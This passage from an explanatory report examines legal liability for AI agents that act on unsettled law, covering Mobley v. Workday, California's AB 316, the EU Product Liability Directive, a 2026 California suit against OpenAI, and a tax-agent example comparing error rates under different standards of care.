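Suppliers can be liable as well. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the theory that Workday, which sells software to screen job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, an applicant could sue the supplier directly. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

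Two newer rules affect these arguments. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes producers liable for defects even if they were not careless. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss, so it would not cover an overpaid tax bill.

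On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, claiming that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what developers must do before they let agents act, but like *Moffatt* and *Mobley*, it doesn't concern the choice between two reasonable readings of a statute.

Under one proposed standard of care, an AI system is unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Lawfare describes this as a way to hold AI to a higher standard than a human one. The standard gives odd results when many cases depend on the same unsettled legal question. Before any ruling, the tax agent's expected error rate is 40%, against 48% for the human preparers, so the agent looks reasonable. If the broad reading then wins, the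 agent's actual error rate is 100%, against 60% for the preparers, and it looks unreasonable. Courts would need to judge the agent's policy by what the company knew when it filed the returns.

Strict liability would avoid that question by making the company pay whenever a court rejected its reading of the law. Blycha and colleagues doubt that businesses could manage this exposure without better legal infrastructure. Insurers might also hesitate, because they can pool 20,000 unrelated mistakes, but a single shared reading would produce either no claims or $22 million in claims at once. Cybersecurity insurance seems to have done little to improve security practices.

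Liability is weakest where the agent works for the government. A customer can sue a tax company, but immunity rules often protect US officials and agencies from claims for damages. If a benefits office's agent misreads "good cause", a parent may win the grant on appeal but have no claim for the months without it. Few participants at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The case for deciding before deployment what an agent may do when the law is unclear is therefore strongest for government agents.
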